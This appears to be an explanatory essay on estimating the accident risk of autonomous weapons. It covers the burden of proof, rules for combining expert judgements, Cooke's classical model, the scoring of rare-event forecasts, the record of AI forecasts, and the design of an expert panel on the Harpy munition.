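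The Red Cross objects to weapons that target people both on ethical grounds and because they endanger civilians. Campaigners against these weapons hold that letting a machine decide to kill a person treats that person as data. This ethical objection would apply even to a weapon that never had an accident. People who hold it are still likely to mention accidents, because accidents persuade audiences whom the ethical argument does not. Their opponents may then assume that fewer accidents would end the dispute.

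Who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a weapon is deployed, even when everybody accepts the same data. Suppose that a weapon completes 3,000 realistic trials without an unintended engagement, and that all sides would accept a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the army has to prove that the weapon meets this standard, the weapon is not deployed, because the trials show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the critics have to prove that the weapon falls short, it is deployed. They would have needed at least two failures in the 3,000 trials, because a weapon that exactly met the standard would have a 26 percent chance of at least one.

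European planning law had a similar split at the time of the ammonia exercise. French planners looked at how far the lethal effects of a serious accident could reach, while Dutch planners also considered how often one would happen. Lauridsen and colleagues report a general impression that the French approach usually keeps homes further from the hazard. In the same way, campaigners who reason from the worst thing a weapon could do can disagree with officials who reason from failure rates, even when both accept every number in the analysis.

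Early in 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute of this kind with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that such weapons might one day matter for national defence. After Anthropic refused, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

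Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed more sharply over whether a supplier may forbid a use that the law permits than over reliability, which was less central to the dispute than Amodei's statement might suggest. Neither side published a failure rate for Claude in a weapon, and a Pentagon spokesman said the department didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows more about how it would use them and what safeguards it would add. Anthropic also had its reputation at stake, and the Pentagon its freedom to act. Joint tests on realistic tasks could have produced evidence about reliability that both had reason to accept, but would not have determined who has the final say over how the models are used.

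## How far combining expert judgements helps

An official who asks three experts how likely a weapon is to fail may get three very different estimates. The official can combine them into a single figure to inform a decision, but different methods of combining them can produce results that differ almost as much as the original estimates.

### Three rules and three answers

Suppose three experts put the chance that a weapon will cause an unintended engagement in its first year at 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 20 percent. The average is about 7 percent, while the median, or middle estimate, is 1 percent.

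A third rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0136

These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.3 percent. A ministry that rejects any weapon with a risk above 5 percent would reject this one if it used the average but approve it under either of the other two rules. The choice of rule matters more here than raising the middle expert's estimate from 1 to 5 percent, which would increase the average only from 7.0 to 8.4 percent.

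The average makes sense if one of the experts is right and the official has no idea which. The reasoning is the same as for weighting a contractor's calculation by the chance that it is sound, and one high estimate can dominate the result. The median suits cases where an extreme answer may come from a misunderstanding or a hidden motive, because the third expert could say 90 percent instead of 20 without changing it. But if that expert has noticed a flaw that the other two missed, using the median discards the warning.

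The geometric mean of odds suits experts whose estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but one very small estimate can lower it sharply. If the first expert said one in a billion instead of 0.1 percent, the average would stay near 7 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall about a hundredfold, to 1 in 7,300. An official could calculate all three figures. If they lead to different decisions, finding out why one expert said 20 percent is more useful than arguing about which rule to use.

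Averaging can also mislead when experts give ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert who is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value is better because it keeps both ranges in the result.

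The method used to combine experts' judgements can affect accuracy. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the correct number, 200.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that, across 49 panels, averaging the experts' median estimates gave an average error of 1,472 times the true value, though a few enormous misses can dominate such an average. Combining the experts' distributions before taking the median reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value, and giving more weight to the better experts reduced it to 2.2 times.

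### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed the best-known method for identifying the better experts. In his classical model, experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

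The organisers then calculate two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Out of 20 true values, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one below their range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. An expert with exactly those counts scores 1. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges missed 8 of the 20 values, scores about 0.006.

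The other score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. If the second expert scored twice as high as the first on informativeness, the first would still get about 80 times as much weight.

Such large differences in weight are easier to justify because most experts aren't well calibrated. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*.

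Performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in all but one of those studies when the organisers scored them on the same questions they had used to set the weights. For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and scored the panels on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

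The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. A perfect assessor would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is modest. But a range that is too narrow can be dangerous in a safety assessment, so a cautious official might prefer equal weights.

Critics have also questioned the tests. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on new questions and whether it gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. An expert could come close to the right counts by giving 18 extremely wide ranges and two deliberately wrong ones, but the wide ranges would lower the informativeness score. Colson and Cooke say that the scoring rewards honesty over a long series of questions, which is a weaker guarantee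 than rewarding it on each question.

Clemen's own check removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this check is biased, because removing a question shifts weight toward the experts who got it wrong. In their example, a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says it lands heads 80 percent of the time and the other says 20 percent, so they deserve equal weight. Removing one tail from the record gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls from 50 to 32 percent.

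Another complaint is that the experts answer too few test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten are not enough, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to Bolger and Rowe, objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed.

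The test questions may also be related, so that one unexpected event can make an expert wrong about several at once, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In three social science studies, Calleo's main estimates imply that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5 percent. Twenty test questions about a seeker's performance during one rainy week of trials would have the same problem.

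Supporters of the method wrote many of the comparisons that favour it, but the finding that some experts judge uncertainty much better than others seems solid. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the differences between experts were almost never as large as in the real panels. It is less clear whether skill at giving 90 percent ranges for ordinary quantities carries over to estimating the chance of a failure that happens once in 10,000 attacks.

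### Scoring forecasts of rare accidents

One could try to find the best judges of rare accidents by scoring their forecasts directly. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives the event a probability *p*, the score is

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Some researchers use a version that is twice as large.

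The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Leaving out the square would ruin this. Under a rule that used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, somebody who believed that a weapon had a 20 percent chance of an accident would do best to report zero.

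Good and bad forecasts of rare accidents earn almost the same score. Suppose one forecaster gives every weapon a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in a given month, and another gives 1 in 100,000. If each makes 1,000 such forecasts and one accident happens, their average scores are 0.00099900 and 0.00099998. The first forecaster is right about the rate but scores better by only about one millionth of a point.

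With fewer forecasts, the wrong forecaster often wins. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and accidents are independent, the chances are:

| Forecasts resolved | Chance that the forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 has the better score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 37 percent |
| 10,000 | 7 percent |
| 20,000 | 1 percent |

Until an accident happens, the lower forecast always scores better, just as the Shuttle managers looked right for 24 flights. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and would reduce the wrong forecaster's chance of scoring better to 5 percent after 3,000 forecasts. But 3,000 forecasts is still far more than anyone could collect by asking about a few dozen weapons each month for several years.

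### The recent record on AI

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner than forecasts about accidents, and recent ones mostly underestimated progress. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted would take six months usually took between six and 18 months.

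Todd's forecasts were among the higher ones, but some were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

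The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it scored its 2022 tournament, in which participants had failed to persuade one another about the risk of extinction. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6 percent. Across all subjects, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat a simple formula that extended past trends.

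The errors went in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the expected pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75 percent. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

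These results should lower confidence in predictions of what military AI will be able to do in three years, but they don't show that the forecasters are underestimating accidents. Faster progress could make target recognisers more accurate, but it could also lead armies to use them so much more that unintended engagements increase anyway.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both had underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander also says that specialists think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Most useful questions about a weapon are conditional, such as how often it would hit the wrong target if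 an army used it near a busy port.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging expert estimates cancels much of the error when the experts make independent mistakes, because some estimates are too high and others too low. It does not remove an error they all share. If every member of a panel relies on the same trial report, and the trials took place only in clear weather, the whole panel may underestimate failures in fog.

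For *n* equally good experts whose errors have a correlation of *c*, the typical error of the average is

one expert's typical error × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

Cooke compared where the true values fell within different experts' distributions in 40 panels and found an average correlation of 0.39. Using that figure for *c* gives:

| Experts | Remaining error if their mistakes are independent | Remaining error if *c* is 0.39 |
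|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 32 percent | 67 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 63 percent |

Even an unlimited number of such experts would be no better than two or three independent ones. In Cooke's data, larger panels did not have smaller average errors, and he advises looking for better experts rather than adding more.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a contest between forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs was almost level with ten professional forecasters, finishing 0.26 points per question behind. A team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind. Many of the extra programs were probably worse, and some may have shared mistakes because they used the same language models.

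On a weapons panel, the variety of evidence the experts draw on matters more than the number of experts. A panel that already has three engineers from the manufacturer would gain less from a fourth than from a radar specialist who has spent years trying to deceive the seekers that guide weapons to their targets. Combining incident records from several countries would also help if the experts had not already seen them.

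### Discussion, smaller questions and quicker answers

Experts can share evidence by talking, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or confident. The Delphi method is meant to avoid this. Experts give estimates anonymously, a facilitator shows them the group's answers, and they revise their own over several rounds. Hanea, McBride and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the estimates may converge without becoming more accurate. Feedback seems to help more when it includes the experts' reasons.

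Hanea and colleagues tested a variant called IDEA, in which participants answer privately, discuss their reasons and answer again anonymously, and the organisers then combine the second answers. Over four years, 150 people answered questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish leader by a certain date. Most of those who changed their estimates moved toward the actual outcome. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Participants also became more confident after the discussion, but confidence had little relation to accuracy.

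It can also help to break a hard question into parts that are easier to estimate. To estimate how often a drone will kill civilians, experts can estimate how often it will encounter a civilian vehicle, how often it will misidentify one as a target and how often the operator will fail to stop the attack, then multiply the three. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about seven. If all three are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product will be off by a factor of 27. Testers can check some of the steps separately, but the experts may still have missed other ways the drone could kill civilians.

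Comparing experts' forecasts of frequent incidents with the actual counts can also show which experts understand the weapon. Suppose an exercise will include 2,000 mock engagements. One expert expects two mistaken locks on friendly aircraft and another expects 20. Eight or more mistaken locks would favour the second expert, and fewer would favour the first. If one of them is right and the incidents are independent, the chance that the result favours the wrong expert is only about 1 in 1,000. This test is much quicker than waiting for fatal accidents, but an expert who predicts mistaken locks well may still be wrong about how many lead to a launch.

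The organisers should publish each expert's range and reasons as well as the combined figure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and individual experts' own uncertainty each made up about half of the total variation in forecasts about AI. Readers can't see either from a median alone. The reasons also help readers notice when ten similar estimates all depend on the same trial.

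### What to ask about the Harpy

A panel on the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, would first need one situation to judge. The organisers might specify 1,000 launches in one month by trained crews, with a named software version, along a coast with civilian shipping and an enemy who is jamming. They would define an unintended engagement as a dive on anything other than an enemy military radar, or one that kills far more bystanders than the crew expected. Each expert would then give a middle estimate and a 90 percent range for questions like these:

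| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Encounters | In how many of the 1,000 launches would the Harpy detect a civilian radar? |
| Recognition | Out of 1,000 civilian radars it detected, how many would it attack? |
| Deception | How many more launches would go wrong if the enemy sent false signals? |
| Shared flaws | If one Harpy attacked a civilian radar, how many of the next ten would do the same? |
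| Harm | How many people would die in an attack on a ship's radar? |
| Anything else | How many launches would go wrong in a way that the other questions don't cover? |

The panel should include engineers from the manufacturer, crew members, independent testers, specialists in electronic warfare and someone who knows civilian ships' radars. Each member should declare who pays them. They would answer about 20 test questions from different trials, then make private estimates, discuss their reasons and estimate again. The organisers should choose the rule for combining the answers beforehand, so that nobody can pick a rule because its result is convenient. They should also show the results under the other rules.

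Researchers who combine expert judgements should test the wording of their questions first. Even specialists make mistakes with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its account of an expert panel on AI, because of an error involving how a question was framed.

The panel's combined range might run from one unintended engagement in 100,000 launches to one in 200. An official could not honestly replace that range with its midpoint, but could look at which answers made it so wide. If the experts disagreed mainly about how well the seeker recognises targets, testers could fly it past merchant ships for a few weeks and then ask the panel again. If they disagreed mainly about how easily an enemy could deceive the seeker, the money would be better spent on a team that tries to fool it.
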